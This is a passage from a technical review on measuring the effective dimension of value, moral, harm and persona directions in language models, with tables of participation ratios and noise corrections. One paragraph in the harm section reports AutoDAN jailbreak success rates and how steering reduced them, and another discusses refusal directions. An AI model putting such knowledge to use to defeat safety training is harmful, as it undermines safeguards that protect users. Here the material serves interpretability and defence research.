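| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 | 4.0 |
| 500 (halves of 1,000) | 0.994–0.995 | – | 3.5 |
| No noise | 1 | – | 3.5 |

With eight stories per pole, noise triples the participation ratio. The entropy-based rank of the cosine matrix rises from 8.1 to 15.8 and the stable rank from 1.9 to 3.9. The 90% count rises only from 16 to 18, because most of the eigenvalues it includes were small even without the noise.

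Using $m$ times as many texts divides the squared length of the error by $m$, which raises the agreement from $r$ to $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$ (the Spearman–Brown formula). From the agreement at 8 stories, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. For 500 stories it predicts only about 0.98. The measured agreement is higher, probably because the researchers paired the stories differently. For the smaller samples, they drew the stories for the two poles independently. When they split the full set, they kept each story with the antagonist story that shares its setup, so most of the setup cancels in the subtraction. We calculate that this matching reduces noise about as much as quadrupling the number of stories would.

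In the example, the participation ratio stays within about 5% of its true value if $r$ is at least 0.97. Reaching 0.97 takes roughly 370 independently drawn stories per pole, or about 90 matched pairs, by extrapolation from these measurements.

These figures are medians, and value directions tend to converge more slowly than the median. Egoism versus altruism, truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs to converge in all three models. Directions converge more slowly when the two poles use similar words, and a lie often uses the same words as a true statement. Unequal reliability can also make one value look more distinct from the others than it is. If all true cosines are 0.5, and $r$ is 0.6 for loyalty but 0.95 for the other values, loyalty has observed cosines of about 0.38 with the others, while they have about 0.48 among themselves. A reader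 could wrongly conclude that the model represents loyalty as a separate concern, when its direction is only noisier.

### Probe accuracy does not certify a direction

A direction can classify well even when it is estimated from too few stories to be stable. With eight stories per pole, two versions of a direction have a cosine of about 0.43, yet either version separates new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. This is because each version has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.43} = 0.66$ with the true direction, which is enough to put most positive stories above most negative ones. The rest of the vector is error, which adds scatter to the scores but does not systematically favor either group. This error affects cosines between directions more, because they shrink in proportion to $r$.

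Accuracy in a small pilot can show which values need more text. Across the 1,036 pairs, the AUROC at eight stories had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how well the direction converged. By 128 stories, the correlation drops to between 0.49 and 0.66 because nearly all the AUROCs are close to 1.

Split-half agreement does not show how much a direction depends on the source of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write the stories. A direction from one model's stories classified the other's almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993 to 0.998), but the directions from the two sets of stories had a cosine of only about 0.87. More stories would not remove this difference, because it comes from how each model writes. Random halves do not reveal it, because both contain stories by both models. Comparing directions extracted separately from each source of text is a stricter test.

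In a study of six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the probes' directions were stable under resampling. Each probe has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training texts, so it may classify well even if its direction is noisy. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the new direction and the one from the full data. A direction counted as stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8.

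This threshold is more lenient than it looks, because a resampled direction shares the error of the full-data direction. For a difference in means, we calculate that the expected cosine is about $1/\sqrt{2-r}$, so pure noise would score 0.71. A score of 0.8 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.44, about what the table shows for eight stories. This conversion is only a rough guide for the foundation directions, because they are probe weights rather than differences in means.

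### Correcting for the noise

Dividing each observed cosine by the reliabilities of its two directions undoes the shrinkage:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{r_i r_j}}.$$

Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. The reliabilities have to be for directions computed from the same amount of text as the final ones. If a researcher splits the texts in half to measure agreement but uses all of them for the final directions, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the agreement between halves, $r$, to a full-sample reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. An agreement of 0.43 between halves becomes 0.60 for the full set, and skipping this step overcorrects.

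Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, uses the correction to check whether noise explains a surprisingly low cosine. A chat model's refusal direction, which separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, had a cosine of 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the same model before safety training. Both directions had a reliability of 0.99, so the correction only raised the cosine to 0.156.

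The correction assumes that, apart from sampling noise, the extraction method gives the same direction however much text it uses. This is true of a difference in means, but the weights of a probe can change direction as the training set grows. When reliability is low, the correction also magnifies any remaining error. At $r = 0.43$ it multiplies cosines by 2.3, so some may exceed 1 and the corrected matrix may have negative eigenvalues. The entropy-based rank is then undefined, although the participation ratio can still be calculated from the cosines.

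A further assumption, that the errors spread over many dimensions, fails in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that one coordinate holds 59% of the variance of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B and another holds 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sampling errors are largest where the activations vary most, so in these models they lie largely along the same axis. The mean squared cosine between two error vectors is roughly one divided by the participation ratio of the activations, which was 43 in OLMo-3-7B, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. From these figures we calculate that 20 directions of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 14 in OLMo, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. Noise in Qwen therefore makes value directions look identical instead of independent. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation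 largely solves this, raising the participation ratio of the activations to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama.

The correction also assumes that the errors of different values are independent, which fails if the values share any texts. A safer version takes each inner product across two separate halves of the data, marked (1) and (2):

$$\hat c_{ij} = \frac{v_i^{(1)} \cdot v_j^{(2)}}{\sqrt{\big(v_i^{(1)} \cdot v_i^{(2)}\big)\big(v_j^{(1)} \cdot v_j^{(2)}\big)}}.$$

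The vectors here are unscaled differences in means. Each product uses vectors from separate halves of the texts, so shared errors cannot raise the cosine. Averaging with the halves swapped makes the matrix symmetric. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared neighbouring concepts across halves to avoid shared errors. Warmth and empathy, for example, have a cosine of 0.943 in Qwen3-8B, but for every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

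*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies the same remedy to a related measurement, the dimension of a set of tokens, each represented by its average internal state over many contexts. Noise in those averages adds roughly the same variance in every dimension, which raises the participation ratio towards the dimension of the whole space. A finite sample also makes the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are, which lowers the ratio. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the ratio from the covariance between them removes the upward bias.

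*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the downward bias for recordings of neurons. With $P$ stimuli, $Q$ neurons and a true dimension of $\gamma$, the reciprocal of the estimated ratio is about $1/P + 1/Q + 1/\gamma$. The paper's correction for noise multiplies entries from two repeated trials. A language model normally gives identical activations for the same text, so separate halves of the texts have to replace the repeated trials.

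Resampling the texts with replacement to compute error bars adds noise to every direction, on top of the noise already there. In the example with $r = 0.92$, the true participation ratio is 3.5 and the original estimate is 4.0, but the resampled ratios would centre on 4.5. Resampling within each half and recomputing the cross-half cosines avoids this, because the two halves still have independent errors.

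### A shared contrast makes directions look alike

Instead of pairing every text with its own counterpart, a researcher can collect one set of neutral texts and subtract its mean from the mean for each value. Let the mean activation for value $i$ be $m + u_i$, where $m$ is the average over all values and $u_i$ is what distinguishes this one, and let $\mu_0$ be the mean of the neutral texts. The direction is then

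$$v_i = (m - \mu_0) + u_i = b + u_i.$$

Every value direction includes the vector $b$. It contains whatever separates the value texts as a whole from the neutral texts, such as emotional tone, conflict between people or the style of the model that generated them. If the $u_i$ all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another and to $b$, every cosine equals $\lVert b\rVert^2/(\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2)$. When $b$ makes up half of each direction's squared length, the cosines are 0.5, and 20 values have a participation ratio of 3.5 even though their $u_i$ are perpendicular.

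Part of $b$ may be a real feature of the model, such as a general sensitivity to moral content, and part may come only from the texts. The cosines do not distinguish the two, and more texts of the same kind would not help.

A shared neutral set also gives every direction the same sampling error. Suppose the value texts do not differ from the neutral ones at all, and every group has the same number of texts. Each direction is then $e_i - e_0$, the error of its own mean minus the error of the neutral mean, and any two of them have a cosine of about 0.5. The participation ratio for 20 such directions is again 3.5, although they contain nothing but noise. A neutral set ten times as large lowers the cosine to 0.09 and raises the ratio to 17.3, near the 20 one would expect from independent noise. (These are our own calculations, for noise that spreads over many dimensions.)

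The two effects of noise can cancel. If the true cosines are 0.5 and the groups are equal in size, the shared error adds as much overlap as the independent errors remove, and the participation ratio is 3.5 at every sample size. A ratio that stays constant as the researcher adds texts is therefore not evidence that the directions are reliable. Giving each value its own neutral texts, as in the study of six foundations, removes the shared error but not the systematic part of $b$.

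Another design contrasts each concept with all the others on the list. Subtracting the mean of the others equals subtracting the overall mean, up to a scale factor, so $b$ disappears. But each direction then depends on what else is on the list. Scherbakov and colleagues criticise a study of emotions that used this design. Most of the other emotions on such a list are negative, so a direction for calm measured against their average mainly separates positive from negative feeling and does little to distinguish calm from anxiety. Many emotion directions would then lie near one axis, some pointing each way, which would lower the participation ratio. Writers also usually produce the texts for each emotion independently, so differences in topic and style can affect the directions.

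Scherbakov and colleagues contrast each concept with its own matched antagonist, which avoids both the dependence on the list and these differences of topic. The directions still have something in common, since most virtues are pleasant and most vices are unpleasant, and the leading axis of the 1,036 concepts runs from good to bad.

### The 385-dimension result

The choice of which vectors to count can distort the figure far more than noise does. In the refusal study, Reblitz-Richardson extracted one moral direction from each of the datasets Moral Stories, Understanding Fables and ETHICS. The study also considered a method without averaging, which pools the differences between the moral and neutral text from every pair and counts the components that carry 90% of their squared length. The count was 385 in OLMo-3-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

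The 385-dimensional subspace is not specific to morality, so 385 is not a count of the model's moral dimensions. Refusal directions, a direction for the speaker's persona and random directions all had projections of 0.7 to 0.8 onto the subspace, where 1 would mean lying entirely inside it. A high projection therefore does not show that a direction is moral. A direction drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions would have a projection of about $\sqrt{385/4096} = 0.31$. The random directions' much higher projections suggest that they followed the natural spread of the model's activations, and that the subspace covers most of that spread.

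This happens because the two sides of a pair differ in more than their moral content. One of Reblitz-Richardson's pairs contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with a driver who waits for a traffic light. Another contrasts a woman who returns extra change with one who counts her change. The first difference also includes an injury and a traffic light, and the second includes a cashier's mistake. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of these details and leaves what the pairs share. Pooling the individual differences keeps all the details, so each new topic adds dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the result "content rank, not moral rank".

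The spectrum has the same explanation. The singular values begin at 31, 18, 15 and 14, then decline with no break to mark where moral structure ends. In Moral Stories alone, the dominant moral direction carries 7.5% of the variance of the differences. The number of directions needed to reach 90% therefore depends almost entirely on how varied the stories are, because those directions must also cover about 89% of the remaining variance (our own arithmetic).

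Pooled differences are still usable if the researcher chooses the cut-off by another criterion. Elsewhere in the same study, Reblitz-Richardson keeps at most the 16 leading axes of these differences and checks how much of the average moral contrast they capture. The first axis alone captures 97% of it, which is nearly all of what the moral texts have in common, but a 90% threshold on the variance adds hundreds more axes.

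### What each null comparison rules out

To interpret a participation ratio of 4, researchers need to know what ratio the same procedure would give if the values had no structure. They can construct this baseline in several ways, each of which tests for a different error.

| Comparison | What it keeps from the real analysis | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random unit vectors | Number of directions, size of the space | Overlap by pure chance |
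| Random vectors with the activations' covariance | The model's dominant axes as well | Overlap that comes only from those axes |
| Random swaps of value and contrast labels | The texts, sample size and extraction method | Directions that consist of sampling noise |
| Random swaps of value names among the value texts | The contrast set and any common component as well | One common direction plus noise |
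| Matched non-moral concepts | The whole recipe, applied to other content | A common component that the recipe produces |

Random unit vectors are the weakest baseline, since almost any real overlap exceeds it. In the refusal study, the cosine between the refusal directions before and after safety training is 0.155. That is about 13 times the 0.012 expected from random unit vectors, but only about twice 0.070, the 95th percentile for covariance-matched vectors. Reblitz-Richardson takes the cosine as evidence of a weak precursor, which is reasonable given the covariance-matched baseline but would be too cautious if random unit vectors were the only comparison.

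Covariance matching fails in models with a few dominant coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95% level for the cosine between two matched random vectors was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen. In Qwen, no set of values could overlap enough to stand out from this baseline, so a negative result would be meaningless. The main remedy is to standardise each coordinate, then recompute both the directions and the baseline. A positive control helps to detect the problem. At the token just before OLMo-3 begins its answer, directions already known to be moral projected onto the moral subspace at 0.40 to 0.47, below the random level of 0.557. Because the test could not detect known moral directions at that token, a low score for any other direction there would be uninformative.

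The two kinds of label swap are easy to confuse. Swapping the labels "expresses the value" and "contrast" within each value destroys the value directions and shows what noise alone would produce. If the values share a neutral set, doing this separately for each value also scrambles their shared error, so this baseline misses the overlap that the neutral set creates. Swapping the value names among the value texts, while leaving the contrast texts alone, keeps that overlap and tests whether the model separates values such as care and loyalty at all.

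Neither kind of swap rules out a systematic difference in the texts. Scherbakov and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, without a language model. Its median AUROC was 0.986 on the real labels and 0.48 to 0.50 on swapped ones in the pairs they tested. So the labels carry real information, but a direction could pass the test by tracking vocabulary. They therefore replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs with neutral nouns and extracted the directions again. At layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. The other two were Universalism, one of Schwartz's values, at 0.91 and utilitarian argument at 0.78.

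Swaps can also test for a particular grouping, but a short list may have too few possible groupings to give a significant result. To test whether six foundations form the individualizing and binding clusters, Reblitz-Richardson compares the predicted grouping with every other division into two groups of three. There are only ten divisions, including the predicted one, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.10 and the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Ten values split into two groups of five would give 126 divisions and a smallest possible $p$-value of about 0.008.

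A column shuffle, which permutes each coordinate independently across the rows of a matrix, is more informative about dimension itself. Reblitz-Richardson applies it to activations, where it preserves the variance of each coordinate and destroys the correlations between coordinates. We calculate that shuffling the direction matrix $V$ this way would leave the mean cosine roughly unchanged and make all the cosines nearly equal, provided that $V$ isn't dominated by a few coordinates. For two clusters of three directions, the participation ratio would rise from 3.37 to about 4.57, and that gap would be evidence of structure beyond the common component.

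A matched set of non-moral concepts is the most demanding baseline because it repeats every step, including writing the texts. Reblitz-Richardson built one for the six moral foundations and found a mean cosine of 0.26 for the foundations, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral concepts. The procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the overlap. Emotional intensity still could, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, and testing for it would require a further set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

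## What has been measured for values, morals, harm and personas

Published figures run from 1 dimension for 55 harm directions to 46 for 1,036 broader concepts. Six moral foundations have 5, the highest figure that six directions can give after centring. The studies differ in formula, contrast texts and list length, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Most of the studies do report enough cosines or component shares for us to calculate a participation ratio, or at least an upper limit on one. The mean squared cosine is never smaller than the square of the mean cosine $\bar c$, so

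$$\mathrm{PR} \le \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\bar c^{\,2}}.$$

Unless we credit a study with them, the participation ratios and limits below are our own calculations, for uncentred directions of equal length.

### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson measured the six foundations in three open models from the research institute Ai2. The models are OLMo-2 1B with 16 layers, OLMo-2 7B with 32, and OLMoE-1B-7B with 16. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward modules. The probes separate moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly in both 16-layer models, though each foundation has only 16 test sentences.

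After centring, the 90% count is 5 at every layer of all three models. It is also 5 for six random directions, and for probes trained on OLMo-2 1B before the model itself was trained, even though those probes classify at chance. Reblitz-Richardson prints the full cosine matrices for three layers of OLMo-2 1B, which allow a finer comparison.

| OLMo-2 1B | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Six perpendicular directions |
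|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.216 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0 |
| 90% count, centred (published) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% count, uncentred | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Participation ratio, uncentred | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5 |

Between layers 0 and 7, the uncentred participation ratio falls by 0.4 and neither count changes. Between layers 7 and 15, the ratio changes by less than 0.1, but the uncentred count drops from 6 to 5 because the smallest eigenvalue's share falls from just above 10% to just below it.

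For the remaining layers we have only the mean cosine, which rises from 0.216 at layer 0 to 0.274 at layer 6, falls to 0.232 at layer 13 and ends at 0.262. These values put the upper limit on the participation ratio between 4.4 and 4.9, depending on the layer. The upper limit is 4.6 to 5.1 in OLMo-2 7B and 4.2 to 4.8 in OLMoE. In each model, it varies by only about half a dimension across layers.

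Noise could produce differences of this size. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the new directions at layer 0 had mean cosines of only 0.74 to 0.79 with the originals, below the study's threshold of 0.8. From layer 6 onwards, 59 of the 60 combinations of layer and foundation meet the threshold. In the 7B model, only 110 of 192 do. Noisier directions look more independent, so the higher participation ratio at layer 0 may be due to noise. If we convert the resampling scores to reliabilities and correct the cosines, the ratio becomes roughly 1.5 at layer 0 and 2.6 at layer 7, which reverses the order. The conversion is too rough for probe weights to treat either number as a measurement, but the reversal means we can't tell from the data which layer has more dimensions.

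The probes' random starting weights also add error. Reblitz-Richardson first tracked the foundations through the model's training without fixing the probes' random seed, and the mean cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from one saved version of the model to another. These jumps were larger than the 0.06 range across the finished model's layers, and they disappeared when the seed was fixed.

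In the corrected run, the mean cosine averaged over layers 6 to 15 is 0.06 before training, 0.34 after 5,000 steps and 0.29 after 36,000. Directions with those mean cosines have participation ratios of at most 5.9, 3.8 and 4.2. The 90% threshold count is 5 throughout, so it does not reflect this change.

The extraction method matters more than the layer. At layer 0, differences in means have a mean cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probe weights from the same texts. The higher cosine lowers the upper limit on the participation ratio from 4.9 to 3.3. The choice of neutral texts matters as much as the extraction method. Reblitz-Richardson's six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have a mean cosine of 0.013 and a participation ratio close to 6 when each has its own matched neutral texts. When all six share one set of 40 neutral statements,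 the mean cosine rises to 0.53 and the participation ratio is at most 2.5.

A replication on other texts combines both effects. It uses 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists had validated with human respondents, and subtracts a shared neutral mean. In OLMo-2 7B the mean cosine ranges from 0.42 to 0.62 across layers, so the participation ratio is at most 3.2 where the cosine is lowest and 2.1 where it is highest. The centred 90% count is still 5 at all 32 layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high cosines to the small sample of five vignettes per foundation. A small sample would raise the cosines only if the directions shared the same errors, because independent errors lower cosines. Any difference in style between the vignettes and the neutral sentences would also enter all six directions and raise their cosines.

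The replication also raises a doubt about what the directions represent. At layer 12, the cosine between the two datasets' directions for the same foundation ranges from only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Within the original dataset, directions for different foundations have a mean cosine of 0.41 under the same method, at layer 8. So a care direction resembles the loyalty direction from its own dataset more than it resembles the care direction from the other dataset. Five vignettes give noisy directions, which explains some of the disagreement. But the agreement is too weak to treat the six directions as fixed properties of the model that we could recover from any reasonable set of texts.

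There is no sign of the two clusters that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The centred participation ratios of 4.8 to 4.9 are close to the maximum, whereas the earlier example with two clean clusters had a centred ratio of 2.5. Reblitz-Richardson's test of the predicted grouping gives $p$-values of 0.40 to 0.80 in OLMo-2 1B, but the test has only ten possible groupings, so it could not have reached significance. The study's cluster analysis pairs care with sanctity most often, at 10 of 16 layers, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to their shared concern with protection. We are less sure of this explanation, because the cosine between care and sanctity is below the layer average in all three printed matrices. The algorithm may be grouping them because neither is close to the other four.

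The six foundations also don't account for all the moral directions in these models. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Only about 11% of a dilemma direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by all six foundations. If each direction were just a mixture of its two foundations, all of it would lie in that space, and the 15 directions would have a rank of at most 6. At layer 13 the mean cosine is 0.273 between dilemmas that share a foundation and 0.196 between the others, and the participation ratio of all 15 is at most 8.2. Some of the additional dimensions probably come from style, since the dilemmas are small narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements.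 When Reblitz-Richardson projected everything into the space spanned by the foundations, the dilemmas stopped forming a separate cluster and grouped with the foundations they involve.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes for 55 categories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used ten harmful questions per category and ten ordinary requests as the safe contrast. They trained the probes on the attention module's output at every token, rather than on the residual stream, because test accuracy was slightly higher (0.90 against 0.89).

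Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors and counted the components needed to reach 95% of the sum of squared singular values, using a formula with no centring step. One component was enough at every layer except the second-to-last. When one component accounts for at least 95% of the sum, the participation ratio is at most $1/0.95^2 = 1.11$, and for weight vectors of equal length the root-mean-square cosine between probes is about 0.95 or higher. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one component is enough only at thresholds below 95%.

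The shared axis might be harm itself, but the experiment's design also favors a single axis. Shah and colleagues mention ten safe prompts in total, which suggests that all 55 probes learned to reject the same ten prompts. Each probe could then succeed by detecting whatever makes those prompts unusual. Shah and colleagues also don't report the starting weights or random seeds. If every probe started from the same weights, part of the shared axis could come from those weights. If the probes started from different weights, the result shows that training produced a shared axis despite those differences.

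Other results in the study suggest that the probes are not very specific. The probes for weapons (layer 16) and data theft (layer 19) share nine of their ten highest-scoring words in a separate collection of internet text, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". When Shah and colleagues cluster the probes' weight vectors, the clusters match the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance (mean adjusted Rand index 0.0003, where 1 is a perfect match), so the differences between probes don't appear to follow the kind of harm. On new datasets of harmful requests and math problems, the combined probes average only 65% accuracy.

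The shared axis nevertheless has some connection with harmful behavior in Llama. Steering along it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method of writing prompts that defeat a model's safety training, from 94% to 50%. The same procedure in Qwen2-7B left the rate at 100%. Removing either the axis or all 55 directions from Llama's activations raised the share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests from 89% to 91%. We would expect the two removals to have similar effects if the 55 directions are nearly identical, regardless of what they detect.

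### Several directions for one concept

A set of directions can have one dimension even if the model encodes the same information along several axes. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. Mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The 55 new directions also nearly coincide, and a single component accounts for at least 84% of the sum of their squared singular values at every layer.

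Harmful and safe prompts therefore differ along at least two axes. The first analysis counted only one because every probe had found the same axis first. If the two leading axes are perpendicular, as the procedure intends, all 110 directions together have a participation ratio of at most 2.5. Training a third and fourth round of probes could raise this ratio further, so training probes only once per concept doesn't set an upper limit on the number of directions along which the concept can be read.

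The debate over refusal is about this second kind of count. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, while Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that concept cones do. A cone is the set of directions made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis directions, and its dimension is the number of independent basis directions. The two accounts are partly compatible, since one direction can be enough to control a behavior even if others also control it. Neither account gives the effective dimension of a set of different values. A model could have a five-dimensional cone for refusal and still represent 55 kinds of harm along one common axis, or it could have a single direction for each of ten values, with all ten perpendicular.

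### A thousand concepts in one model

The largest set comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who analysed their 1,036 concept directions at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The effective dimension of this set ranges from about 4 to 46, depending on the measure. They report a participation ratio of 10.3. The largest component carries 23.8% of the squared singular values, which gives a stable rank of 4.2. Four components carry 50%, six carry 64%, and 46 are needed to reach 90%.

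The gap between 10 and 46 comes from a long tail. Each component after the sixth carries less than 2.5% of the total, so the first ten together carry less than 74%. The tail consists of real differences between the directions, not sampling noise, because two versions of a direction computed from separate halves of the stories have a cosine of 0.994 or more. Some of these differences may come from the vocabulary of the stories.

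Scherbakov and colleagues name each of the first six components based on the concepts at its two ends. The shares below are for layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the same six components appear in the same order.

| Component | Share | Concepts near its ends |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning trust, collaboration; at the other end, exploitation |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols, order; spontaneity |
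| Authenticity | 10.0% | Revealing true preferences; telling people what they want to hear |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking influence and status; non-retaliation under pressure |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty; its antagonists, such as feigning certainty |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity, following customs; their antagonists, such as independence |

From these shares, we calculate a participation ratio between 9.9 and 11.6 for Llama, close to the 10.3 for Qwen. The components themselves are also similar, as the concepts' positions on a component correlate at 0.93 to 0.99 between models, including a third, gemma-2-9b. The list and stories are the same for all three models, so the agreement does not show that another list would produce the same six components.

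A separate test only partly supports the name "valence" for the leading component. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted a direction from five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. In the middle layers, its cosine with the mean of all 1,036 concept directions, which closely tracks the leading component, is about 0.3. That is far higher than expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, but it means that less than a tenth of the review direction's squared length lies along the mean. Approval of products and approval of virtues therefore overlap, but the leading component also contains much else.

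The dimension depends heavily on the list of concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues grouped the concepts into families at layer 21, using only their directions. We calculated limits for five of these families, treating each one as the whole list.

| Family | Number of concepts | Mean cosine | Participation ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
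| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Control and dominance | 74 | 0.49 | 4.0 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 6.3 |

An algorithm chose these families for their similarity, so low figures are expected. But researchers also choose their lists by topic, and a list of 67 traits related to warmth would have about two dimensions in the same model where a broader list has ten.

### Personas and roles

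Sets of persona directions have a lower effective dimension than most sets of the same size. Herrmann and colleagues extracted directions for eight styles of reasoning, such as planner, solver and verifier, from four models and report the following participation ratios. The mean cosines, ignoring sign, are 1 minus their mean cosine distances.

| Model | Participation ratio (of 8) | Mean cosine, ignoring sign | Layer chosen for steering |
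|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.27 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.48 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.42 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.55 | 31 |

Herrmann and colleagues chose a steering layer for each model, and the choices range from the first layer to the last (last column). If the participation ratios come from those layers, differences between the models could be due to depth, and one figure per model can't separate the two effects. The table therefore may not show that the ordinary chat model (first row) has more distinct personas than the three reasoning models.

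The overlap is also very uneven. Averaged over the models, the cosine is about 0.75 between solver and verifier and about 0.18 between interpreter and planner. Unequal cosines lower the participation ratio below the limit set by the mean cosine alone, which is 5.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Unequal vector lengths may lower it further.

Herrmann and colleagues warn that their extraction method may reduce the dimension. For every persona, they compare answers under an instruction to adopt a style ("Respond like a strategic planner") with answers under an instruction to avoid it ("Do not plan or outline"), and all the prompts follow one template. Any general difference between the two kinds of instruction therefore enters all eight directions. The worry is realistic, because Han and colleagues found such a component, related to compliance, in the value directions they extracted from prompted answers.

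They also predicted whether a model's answer was correct from how its activations projected onto the eight personas over the course of the answer. These predictions were not clearly better than those from eight random directions. Apparently, a few directions of any kind capture most of what is predictive here, so although the result fits a low dimension, the personas' small number of dimensions need not reflect how reasoning is organised.

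*The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that the first principal component of vectors for roles a model can play, such as consultant or analyst, orders the roles by how closely they resemble the model's default assistant. Subtracting the mean role vector from the default assistant's mean activation gives a similar axis. Its similarity with the first component is above 0.60 at every layer of three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each. In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other end.

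This stability across layers concerns which axis leads, not the number of dimensions. A leading component can be easy to recognise but carry only a quarter of the total, as valence does among the 1,036 concepts. *The Assistant Axis* recommends the subtraction over principal component analysis for other models, because the first component in those models may be a different axis. Anyone who compares the leading share between models or layers should first check that the same axis leads in each.

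A model could have many personas even if its persona space has a low dimension. In their philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe persona directions as organising profiles of dispositions, from which the model selects one to suit the context. Three axes can hold any number of distinct profiles, but the dimension limits how independently the traits can vary between profiles.

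### Schwartz's values and the shape of a circle

Schwartz's theory predicts that the ten values form a circle, with a participation ratio of 2. The ten shared axes that Han and colleagues built from intrinsic and prompted directions come closest to this prediction. Their first two components hold 72.5% of the variance, from which we calculate a centred participation ratio of at most 3.7, out of a maximum of 9 for ten directions. Han and colleagues also rotated and scaled the theoretical circle to fit the ten points (Procrustes analysis) and report a strong match for the higher-order groups.

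*Steering Geometry* (2026) compares several ways of extracting or training steering vectors for 20 Schwartz values. It measures how well the vectors fit the theory's circle by correlating the similarity of each pair of vectors with the angle between the two values in the theory. A rank correlation tests whether the pairs are in the right order, and a Pearson correlation tests whether the similarities also change in proportion to the angles. The SAS method reproduces the circle most clearly, while OPT scatters the values with no visible organisation and does worse than raw activations. Failing to find the circle with one kind of vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

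A good fit to Schwartz's theory also barely constrains the dimension. For example, 20 directions could each have 25% of their squared length in a component common to all of them, 10% in the plane of a perfect circle and 65% in a direction of their own. The cosine between two values is then 0.25 plus 0.10 times the cosine of their angle on the circle. The rank correlation with the theory is perfect, but we calculate a participation ratio of 9.0. Conversely, 20 values that form two tight, perpendicular clusters have a participation ratio of 2 but do not form a circle. To support the theory, a study would need both a good correlation and a large share of variance in the plane, as Han and colleagues report for their shared axes.

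### Why the figures disagree

Putting the main sets on one scale removes differences in formula and centring. The last column also removes the effect of list length by converting each participation ratio into a root-mean-square cosine.

| Set | Directions | Contrast | Participation ratio | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations, OLMo-2 1B | 6 | Matched neutral sentences | 4.4 to 4.8 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
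| Moral vignettes, OLMo-2 7B | 6 | One shared neutral mean | At most 2.1 to 3.2 | At least 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Reasoning personas, four models | 8 | Opposite instruction | 1.9 to 3.7 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Kinds of harm, Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | Probably ten shared prompts | At most 1.1 | At least 0.95 |
| Broad concepts, Qwen3-8B | 1,036 | Matched antagonist stories | 10.3 | 0.31 |

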